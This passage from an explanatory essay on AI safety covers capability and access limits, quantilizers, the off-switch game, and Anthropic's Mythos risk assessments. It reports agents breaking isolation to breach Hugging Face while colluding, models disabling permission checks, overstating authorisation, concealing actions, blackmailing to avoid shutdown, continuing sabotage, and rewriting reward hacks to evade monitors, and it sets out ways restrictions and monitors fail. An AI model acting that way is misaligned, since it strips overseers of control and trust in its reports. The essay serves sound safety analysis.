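Even an accurate test result may no longer hold once the system is in use. People might connect the system to new software or find a better way of prompting it, as researchers did when they discovered that language models do better if they reason step by step. A system that keeps learning while in use might pick up steps towards a biological weapon from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task.

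Capability tests give less assurance when many copies of a system will run. If testers run 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task and see no successes, they can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. If a million copies later each made one independent attempt, as many as 3,000 might succeed. *Safety Cases* says that its arguments are generally impractical for large collections of systems, and Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to future research.

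The fourth assumption can fail even if the AI system stays the same, for example if a power company lays off half its security staff. Goemans and colleagues would require developers to revise the safety case when the threats change, but developers can do this only if someone notices the change.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that future safety cases could assign probabilities. If each of the four assumptions independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81 percent. That leaves up to a 19 percent chance that the system has enough power to cause a catastrophe. The actual risk may be much lower, because a system can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty. But to reduce the upper bound to 0.1 percent, which *Safety Cases* gives as an example of an acceptable risk, each assumption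 would need about a 99.975 percent chance of being true.

Few people could honestly claim to be that certain about what an AI system can't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument based on a list of capability "red lines", but does not claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

### How quickly findings expire

In 2024, *Safety Cases* stated that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server or support themselves on the internet. It described them as seemingly "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. That description is hard to apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026.

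Test results have also changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The change from getting halfway to sometimes finishing matters more, because an attacker may gain little from an incomplete attack.

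A simple calculation shows why complete success can appear suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all work, and each succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Testers who counted only complete attacks would see almost no progress between 80 and 90 percent, but a great deal between 90 and 98 percent. A system that has never finished the attack may therefore be much closer to doing so than testers would infer from its record. This is a good reason to measure performance on separate steps and easier tasks, as *Safety Cases* recommends.

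Developers' own classifications have also risen quickly. OpenAI began treating a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026 and classified a later one as "Critical" in September. This classification and AISI's results concern only hacking, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, so they don't show that any system could overcome everyone who would resist it. But they show that a safety case based on limited hacking ability might not apply to a model released a few months later.

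A finding that a model is weak still holds after a better model appears, as long as the old model's weights are fixed and people use it with the same tools against the same defences. But the developer can't reuse the argument for a successor. *Safety Cases* proposes approving systems for a limited period, reassessing them before extending approval, and withdrawing it early if new evidence undermines the case.

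To keep the inability argument valid, developers would eventually have to give up much of what makes AI useful. *Safety Cases* considers a system that could automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in a large economy. Such a system would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself on the internet. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects both inability and control arguments to fail eventually. Developers would then have to show that a system capable of causing harm would reliably choose not to.

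Specialised systems could postpone this problem. A system that searches for cancer treatments has to understand biology, but it doesn't need to be good at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Specialisation helps less when the useful ability is itself dangerous, because some of the knowledge needed to design a drug could also help someone design a pathogen.

### Why one developer's limit does not bind others

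A company that stops before its systems become dangerous can't guarantee that its competitors will stop too. Its restraint might even give them more customers and a stronger reason to continue. An inability argument limits the risk only from the systems it covers, so a system that someone else builds could still cause a catastrophe.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem harder. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. Their emergency plan would therefore fail, so the original safety case would have to anticipate much more. *Safety Cases* treats secure weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments. A developer that publishes its weights has to rely largely on arguments from inability, and must show that the model would remain harmless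 even after other people retrained it.

If one company withholds a dangerous model, the delay before others can use the same ability depends on how far other developers lag behind. Suppose open-weight models match the best closed models after nine months. A company discovers in January that its new model has a dangerous hacking ability, and decides not to release it. By October, anyone could download a model with the same ability, unless the open-weight developers also held back. If defenders needed a year to repair the weaknesses it could exploit, vulnerable systems would be exposed for three months. The lag can differ between abilities, so an average across many tests may not match the lag for the ability that matters most.

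The company could still make use of the delay by giving defenders early access to its model, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable one. But safety would then depend on finishing the repairs in time, rather than on a guarantee that the system can't cause harm.

### Limits on how hard a system optimises

Developers could also limit how thoroughly a system searches for the best way to achieve its goal. In the example of the town and its parks, a flawed goal did little damage until the system pursued it to the extreme. A system that stopped earlier might be safe even with the same goal.

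Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks the actions by its estimate of how well each would serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q (the top 1 percent if q is 0.01).

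Suppose a stock trader is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, one of which would crash the market. The trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random from the 10,000 plans it expected to be most profitable. If the disastrous plan were among them, the chance of choosing it would be one in 10,000. A system that always chose the most profitable plan might choose the disastrous one every time.

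According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, Taylor proved that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary actions. This is because a quantilizer never picks any action more than 1/q times as often as it occurs in the ordinary set. The bound holds even if every harmful action ranks near the top, and however badly the developers specified the goal.

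The bound covers a single decision, and the risk grows with each decision a system makes. The table assumes that ordinary actions have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, that the quantilizer is as dangerous as the bound allows, and that the decisions are independent.

| q | Chance of disaster per decision | Chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
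| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

With q = 0.01, the expected number of disasters over 10,000 decisions is one. A busy system could make that many decisions in a day, so the guarantee is useful only if ordinary behaviour is already extremely safe.

Ordinary human behavior also has to be safe when an AI system does it. Sending an e-mail to a colleague is harmless, but a million copies of a system sending e-mails at once might bring down a network. The system also needs an accurate model of what people ordinarily do. If the model overestimates how common a terrible action is by a factor of a thousand, the bound on that action becomes a thousand times weaker.

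The proof also covers only harms. Ordinary actions might look acceptable on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. A quantilizer could select the harmful actions and miss the beneficial ones, so the bound would not apply to the net result.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a dangerous plan has three steps, and at each one an ordinary person has a 1 percent chance of choosing the action that continues it, so the person would complete the plan one time in a million. If the dangerous action always ranks first, it makes up the entire top 1 percent, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately will take it every time and complete the plan. Each choice stays within the bound for that decision, but the earlier choices have led the system into a situation where even an ordinary person would be much more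 likely than one in a million to complete the plan.

Developers could avoid this problem by making the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once. But the bound limits good plans as well as bad ones. If a scientist following ordinary methods would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million. Lowering q would make the system more inventive but also weaken the guarantee.

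How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter.

Satisficing is a simpler idea, in which a system accepts any plan that is good enough. It gives a weaker guarantee because a catastrophic plan may also be good enough. For example, if a system has to be 99 percent sure of making one paperclip, it could buy some wire and bend it, but taking over the world might also meet the standard. The rule doesn't determine which plan the system will choose. If the system considers simple plans first, it will probably buy the wire, but then its safety comes from the order of the search rather than from the rule.

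A satisficing system might also build another system that maximises, since this can be an effective way to get a good-enough result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer could avoid this if ordinary people would rarely build such a system. That protection would weaken if people began routinely handing important decisions to powerful AI systems.

### Short time horizons

Another proposal is to build systems whose goals concern only the near future, so they have less reason to seize power. Commercial demand for long-term work may discourage developers from building them, and even an hour may be long enough for a very fast and capable system to do great damage.

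Thompson objects that short horizons could make a powerful system more harmful, because in his model only a patient ruler prefers taxing people to taking everything at once.

Both sides could be right, because they are describing different stages. Suppose a system loses 20 units of value now by seizing power and gains 10 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ per period, the later gains are worth 10δ/(1 − δ). For a patient system with δ = 0.9, that is 90, far more than the initial loss, so it would seize power. For an impatient system with δ = 0.2, the later gains are worth only 2.5, so it would not.

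But if people gave the impatient system control of their economy, it would not have to work to gain that control, and Thompson's reason to expect plunder would apply. A short horizon is therefore more useful for discouraging a system from seizing power than for making it safe once it has power. Developers who rely on short horizons should be especially careful about what they put under the system's control.

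### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argues that developers should not make a system's safety depend on their guesses about what it can't do. He asks them to imagine that the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If this would lead to disaster, they should treat the system's design as faulty, even if they don't expect the system ever to gain such power.

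He compares this to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. Even if the next such alignment were a hundred years away, NASA's engineers would conclude that the software had a serious bug, and the rare case might have exposed a more general mistake.

A system can pass the test by failing safely, for example by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself, even if it couldn't use unlimited power well. Yudkowsky would have the system itself detect a sudden gain in power and wait for approval, because programmers could notice the gain and press a pause button only if it were slow enough for them to react. He would also have the system choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, so that new abilities would not automatically give it new plans to act on.

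One reply, in line with Carlsmith's point about unlimited power, is that no person passes the test, yet societies manage fairly well. This is less reassuring for AI, because a person's abilities stay within a fairly narrow range, whereas developers can make a system much more capable or run a million copies of it. But people have no built-in mechanism that makes them stop when they gain too much power, and developers might be able to give an AI system one.

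A comment on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a copy of the same article, raises a more technical objection. An AI system may consist of many parts that check one another. Requiring the whole system to stay safe even if only one part became omniscient would be very ambitious, and perhaps unnecessary if such a large gap between parts is unlikely to arise unnoticed. A reply insists that the system should detect a growing gap and either limit the stronger part or shut down. But the detector would have to keep working against the stronger part, so it would need some of the robustness that the test demands of the rest of the system.

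Nobody can run the test either, so developers would have to predict the result from the system's design and how it behaves in much safer situations. If they can't verify a trained system's goals, they may be no more confident in that prediction than in an argument that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe.

The test is therefore more useful as an aim for designers than as a condition for releasing a system. Yudkowsky himself accepts limits on capability. He would first design a system to be safe no matter what it could do, then assume that the design had failed and add barriers that would hold against a system with realistic powers. Developers who can't yet design such a system have only the barriers, which they would need to strengthen or replace as their systems improved.

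## What limits on access guarantee

Developers who can't show that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to prevent one by limiting the system's access. Unlike limits on capability, limits on access leave the system's knowledge and skills intact and restrict what it can act on. A bomb-maker in an empty prison cell still knows how to make bombs, but he has nothing to build one with. A locksmith in the same cell is harder to contain, because he might be able to use what he knows to get out.

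### Ways to limit access

Developers can isolate a system, give it narrow permissions, allow it only to answer questions, or keep the means to switch it off.

| Measure | What people restrict | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Connections to the outside world | A system runs on a computer with no internet connection. | People carry its output outside and act on it. |
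| Narrow permissions | Tools and accounts | An accounting system can read invoices but can't make payments. | It misreports an invoice, and a person pays the wrong amount. |
| Question-answering only | The kind of output | A system recommends a drug but can't order it. | A doctor follows a harmful recommendation. |
| Off switch | How long the system runs | An operator cuts the power to a data centre. | The operator notices the problem too late, or a copy is running elsewhere. |

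All of these measures make a system less useful. Restricting it to answering questions matters little when people only want advice, but the system might still have reasons to seek more access. Stuart Russell pointed out in 2019 that it could benefit from extra computing power and from influence over which questions people ask. It might also deliberately give misleading answers. Bostrom suggested building several question-answering systems with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the systems agree. This would catch a misleading answer from one system, but not a mistake they all shared.

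### Limits as a supplement to good goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the methods for controlling a very capable system into two groups. Motivation selection means giving the system goals that people would want it to have. Capability control means limiting what the system can do, including what it can access. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, his examples of capability control include isolation, withholding information, and "tripwires" that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

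Bostrom regards capability control as only a supplement to good goals. Isolation can't be complete, because a system has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Withholding information is unreliable, because a strong system might infer a great deal from very little. According to an account of Bostrom's book by IEET, a technology ethics institute, people would have to restrict a system or give it good goals before it became superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive strategic advantage. A restriction that held against a weak system might fail as the system grew stronger, whereas good goals might continue to protect people.

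Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous goals, and its restrictions would fail to contain a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. The restrictions then reduce the chance of a dangerous system getting out from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a more capable successor were equally likely to have dangerous goals but could defeat the same restrictions 95 percent of the time, the risk would be 9.5 percent, almost as high as with no restrictions.

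The reading group's notes add that restrictions mostly delay the danger, since someone less careful could build an unrestricted system in the meantime. They also say this view may be too pessimistic, because a restricted system might still be very useful or help people reach a more stable position.

The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of cutting an AI system's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. This is a fair point about a system that runs in one known building, but a much weaker one if the system has copies in many data centres. One member of the reading group imagined that stopping a system that had spread widely would require a global blackout lasting days, which would lead to years of economic depression and millions of deaths. People would technically still be able to shut the system down, but they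 might hesitate until it was too late.

### Four ways around a restriction

Kovarik and colleagues give four general reasons to expect restrictions to fail against a sufficiently powerful system. They imagine a robot that seeks power but is useful for answering difficult questions. Its makers draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside.

- The robot could act through others. For example, it might persuade a person to carry out its instructions by promising them power later. Governments, companies and economic pressures could also serve its purposes.
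- It could act through tools or successors, for instance by building a second robot that the order doesn't cover.
- It could act on the restriction itself by rubbing out the chalk. Any barrier is part of the same world that the system can affect.
- It could act in a way that nobody foresaw. People don't fully understand the laws of physics, or everything that follows from the laws they know, so they can't list every way out.

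A concrete wall would be much better than chalk, but it would have the same four weaknesses. But Kovarik and colleagues are discussing systems that can optimise without limit, and they take no position on whether anyone could build one. Against a weaker system, a restriction only has to last until people notice that the system is trying to get past it.

Suppose each attempt to escape has one chance in a thousand of working. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has succeeded, and a system that could keep trying would almost certainly escape eventually. Now suppose people notice one in every hundred failed attempts and immediately shut the system down. Its chance of escaping falls to about 9 percent, because people will usually catch it first. This improvement comes entirely from monitoring, since the barrier itself is no stronger. A system that could hide its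 attempts would remove that protection.

### What the undecidability result proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that containment is impossible even in principle. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

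The proof turns a question about harm into a question about halting:

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could determine whether any given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. It runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. Now write a second program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
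4. By applying the checker to the second program, we could therefore find out whether T finishes. This would work for every T and so would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

An undecidability proof shows that no method can correctly classify every possible program, but a particular program may still be possible to classify. For example, the halting problem is undecidable, yet anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will finish. A developer needs to contain one particular system, and may be able to design it so that its behaviour is easier to check.

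The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that blocked every program it couldn't clear would fail to meet this definition because it would sometimes block harmless programs, but it could still keep people safe.

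Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify highly restricted kinds of programs, including some used to schedule trains, but they argue that this approach can't help with a superintelligent system, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They are probably right that nobody could verify such a system completely. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people use laptops safely. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point when they note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day.

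They doubt that we could have this practical confidence in a superintelligent system, because learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to predict. This doubt is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem applies equally to phones.

### The off-switch game

An off switch is useful only if the system doesn't interfere with it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can act immediately, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and giving a person the chance to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

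Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0. The person knows the true value and will allow the action only if it is good. The robot's three choices are worth:

- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 if it acts immediately
- 0 if it switches itself off
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if it defers

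Deferring scores 6 more than the next best choice because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. The person presses the switch only when the action would be harmful, so the robot does better by its own standards when it lets them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly. It gains the smaller of the expected benefit of the action if it is good (6 in the example) and the expected harm if it is bad (8). If the robot is certain that the action is good, the expected harm is zero, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person also makes mistakes, the robot may do better by acting without permission.

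| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a person who is always right | Value of deferring to a person who is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

In the first row, the robot should defer even to the less reliable person, but in the other two it should bypass that person. If the person were right only half the time, deferring would be worth −1 in the first row, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

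Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

Gain from deferring = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here U is the action's value to the person, and p(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The slope p′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the person's decisions depend more on the action's value. If the person pressed the switch at random, the first term would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to accept this.

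It isn't always good for a system to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* cites a later result by Milli and others that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a system that understands their preferences well can serve them better than one that always obeys.

Developers also can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a system that is too uncertain would have a strong incentive to ask but would be too inefficient to be useful. The problem grows with the number of actions a system can choose from, so oversight may be hardest to preserve in systems that make the most complicated decisions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean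 Utilities* (2025) notes that many researchers have found it hard to design systems that are both useful and possible to shut down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model that the person is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. They acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. They also assume that the robot wants to serve the person, which matters even more here. A system that is certain it only wants to make paperclips would learn nothing about its goal from someone reaching for the switch.

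The off-switch game therefore shows what kind of goal would give a system a reason to leave its off switch alone, not how to control a misaligned system. This supports Bostrom's view that restrictions work best when combined with good goals. An alternative is to make a system indifferent to being switched off. Nate Soares and others studied this approach in 2015, but the best they could achieve, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

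### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days working at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

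According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI says its products and customer data were not affected.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, and many of them had impossible tasks. Nothing suggests that they wanted to harm people, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in despite recognising that the activity was unethical and outside the scope of their task, whereas Fortune claims that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

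Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. OpenAI's monitoring had not raised the alarm until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, for example, an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

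OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the weights of the model most responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and committed more computing power to monitoring.

OpenAI stopped training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month.

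Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it then fixed. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

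METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times reports that by then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

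These restrictions failed against systems that were far from all-powerful. The agents got help from one another and found routes that their developers had not foreseen, much as Kovarik and colleagues would predict for a much stronger system. Some of the failures were ordinary mistakes, which tell us little about how well the restrictions would have held if they had been set up correctly. But a developer who relies on access limits has to set them up correctly every time, and the September error came after two months in which OpenAI had strong reason to be careful.

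The incidents also suggest that one failed restriction does not necessarily lead straight to catastrophe. The known damage stayed local, Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing its source, and OpenAI was able to stop and restart training when it chose.

How far this generalises depends on the agents' goals. They were trying to pass a test, so they had little to gain from hiding from people or resisting shutdown afterwards. A system planning a treacherous turn would have a reason to do both. People recovered from these failures partly because they could still see what the agents had done, so the weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions may be more worrying than the break-in itself.

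## How both conditions are assessed in current AI systems

A developer that can't verify a system's goals or guarantee that its restrictions will hold has to estimate how likely the goals are to be misaligned and the restrictions to fail. Anthropic does this in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. A model causes harm by its own actions only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic estimates the chance of an attempt from evidence about the model's propensities, and the chance of success from evidence about the model's abilities and the company's monitoring and security. It then combines the two estimates.

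Anthropic's assessment closely resembles the two-condition argument, but it looks for actions that could make a later catastrophe much more likely, rather than for the catastrophe itself. Such actions include sabotaging safety research or planting weaknesses in software that a future model could exploit. Anthropic's example of a very large increase is a rise of at least half in the probability of a global catastrophe, such as from 2 percent to 3 percent.

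### Testing what a model can do

A model may refuse to answer a question about pathogens even if it knows the answer. To measure what a model can do, developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it published a *System Card* (2026) reporting the model's tests. In one, experts in biology and chemistry worked with a version meant not to refuse requests. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave it a 4. This version still refused occasionally, so the test did not fully separate the model's ability to help from its willingness.

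Anthropic has largely stopped arguing that its models are unable to cause harm by themselves. It believes Mythos Preview may be able to do everything the company's risk scenarios require if the model has enough computing time, is not monitored, and can fail and try again. The company still doubts that the model could do these things secretly and reliably.

| Ability | Test | Result for Mythos Preview |
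|---|---|---|
| Working secretly | Complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing | It succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models had managed roughly 0 percent. |
| Keeping a secret | Protect a password in long conversations with an AI investigator | It couldn't do so reliably, and neither could other recent models. |
| Choosing the right moment | Attempt a side task only when confident of going unnoticed | It attempted one task and succeeded about 35 percent of the time. The same instruction made it less successful on a second set of tasks. |
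| Acting rarely | Perform a harmless action at a set low rate | It did worse than two older models. |

The last two abilities matter because a system that waits to misbehave could use them to pass testing. A model that misbehaved once in a million uses would probably pass every test before its release, and one that could recognise its best opportunity to cause harm would not need many attempts.

These results might understate the danger if the model failed on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because side-task scores have risen plausibly from one generation to the next. But Anthropic was surprised that the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better at keeping the password and acting rarely. The side-task tests may also be unrealistically hard, because the secret instruction is in the prompt and the model can easily repeat it while reasoning. A model with a hidden goal of its own would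 not have that problem.

By September, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks and controlling what appears in their written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Propensity tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed models from several developers in simulated high-stakes jobs, where agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. In earlier experiments of this kind, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Such case studies show that a behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

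Anthropic runs simulations in which an AI investigator tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model, sometimes by giving the model real tools on an isolated computer and copies of the company's own code. Researchers also search the training tasks for any that would reward a model for gaining resources or influence. They found none that scored highly on this measure for Mythos Preview. Automated monitors also examine how the model behaves when employees use it for real work.

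The company found no sign that Mythos Preview had lasting misaligned goals, but the model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles. In fewer than two in a million responses, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. At that rate, 100 million responses could still include nearly 200 such cases. The most serious incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

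Mythos 5.1 had similar faults. According to Anthropic, it sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Monitors found these behaviours in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses they examined. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for Mythos Preview because it covers different behaviour, and both figures leave out anything the monitors missed.

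Outside testers have found further problems. Anthropic reports that when Andon Labs told an early version of Mythos Preview to maximise profits in a simulated business, it was substantially more aggressive than two other Claude models. When another partner asked an early version to continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Both set-ups encouraged bad behaviour, the first by rewarding profit alone and the second by supplying the sabotage, so the results are better evidence of how the models differ than of what any of them would do unprompted.

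AISI has reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards and with internet access. A test like this can reveal tendencies that safeguards would hide, but it doesn't show how often the product with safeguards would do the same.

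### What overreach reveals about goals

A model can break a rule to finish its work without seeking power. Suppose an agent disables a permission check to read a file it needs for a report. It may have no use for the access once the report is finished. In terms of Carlsmith's four factors, the agent has weak inhibitions, but we can infer very little about its ambition from this behaviour.

Anthropic makes a related distinction between two forms of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model pursues much the same bad aims in most situations, though it may hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only under particular conditions. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous because the model is ready to use any good opportunity to pursue its aims.

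Suppose one task in 10,000 offers a real chance to sabotage safety research. A coherently misaligned model could exploit every such task. If a model became misaligned in only one task in 1,000, and this was unrelated to whether the task offered a chance for sabotage, it would be both misaligned and able to sabotage the research in only one task in ten million. Anthropic cautions that the two may be related, since the situations that bring out bad behaviour may also offer good opportunities for it. Rare triggers are also harder to find in testing.

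The overreach that Anthropic observed usually fits a model trying to complete its assigned task and giving too little weight to constraints. This is poor evidence of a lasting aim to gain power. Still, Anthropic thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case could leave a permanent security hole or start a copy of the model outside the company's monitoring. The difference between overreaching to finish a task and seeking power could also shrink as developers assign longer tasks, because an agent running a business for ten years has far more use for money and influence than one writing a report.

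### Why the two estimates are linked

Anthropic's evidence about a model's goals depends partly on its evidence about the model's abilities. The company is moderately confident that Mythos Preview has no dangerous hidden goals because it doubts the model could conceal them throughout testing. It also relies on the model's limited ability to conceal things when it argues that its monitors would catch most harmful attempts. If a successor were better at concealment, both arguments would be weaker.

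A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Assume that a model with good goals always passes an audit and that one with bad goals will eventually attempt something harmful.

| | Current model | Successor better at concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bad goals before the audit | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the audit would expose them | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of bad goals after a clean audit | 0.5% | 3.6% |
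| Chance that an attempt would get past the safeguards | 10% | 40% |
| Combined risk | 0.05% | 1.4% |

The successor's combined risk is about 27 times higher, even though both models were equally likely to have bad goals at the start and both passed the audit.

A test of Anthropic's training monitors suggests that concealment can weaken oversight. The monitors reliably flagged about 90 percent of a set of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model credit without doing the task properly. Researchers then let Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitors had caught, with up to 50 attempts and feedback from the monitor. About 40 percent fell below the threshold for a severe problem, but none did when the model had only one attempt. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard on the monitors, because it doesn't train its models to evade them.

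### How a better-aligned model can be riskier

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned released model "by a significant margin", but says it probably also poses the greatest alignment risk of any of its models so far. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder and more dangerous climbs.

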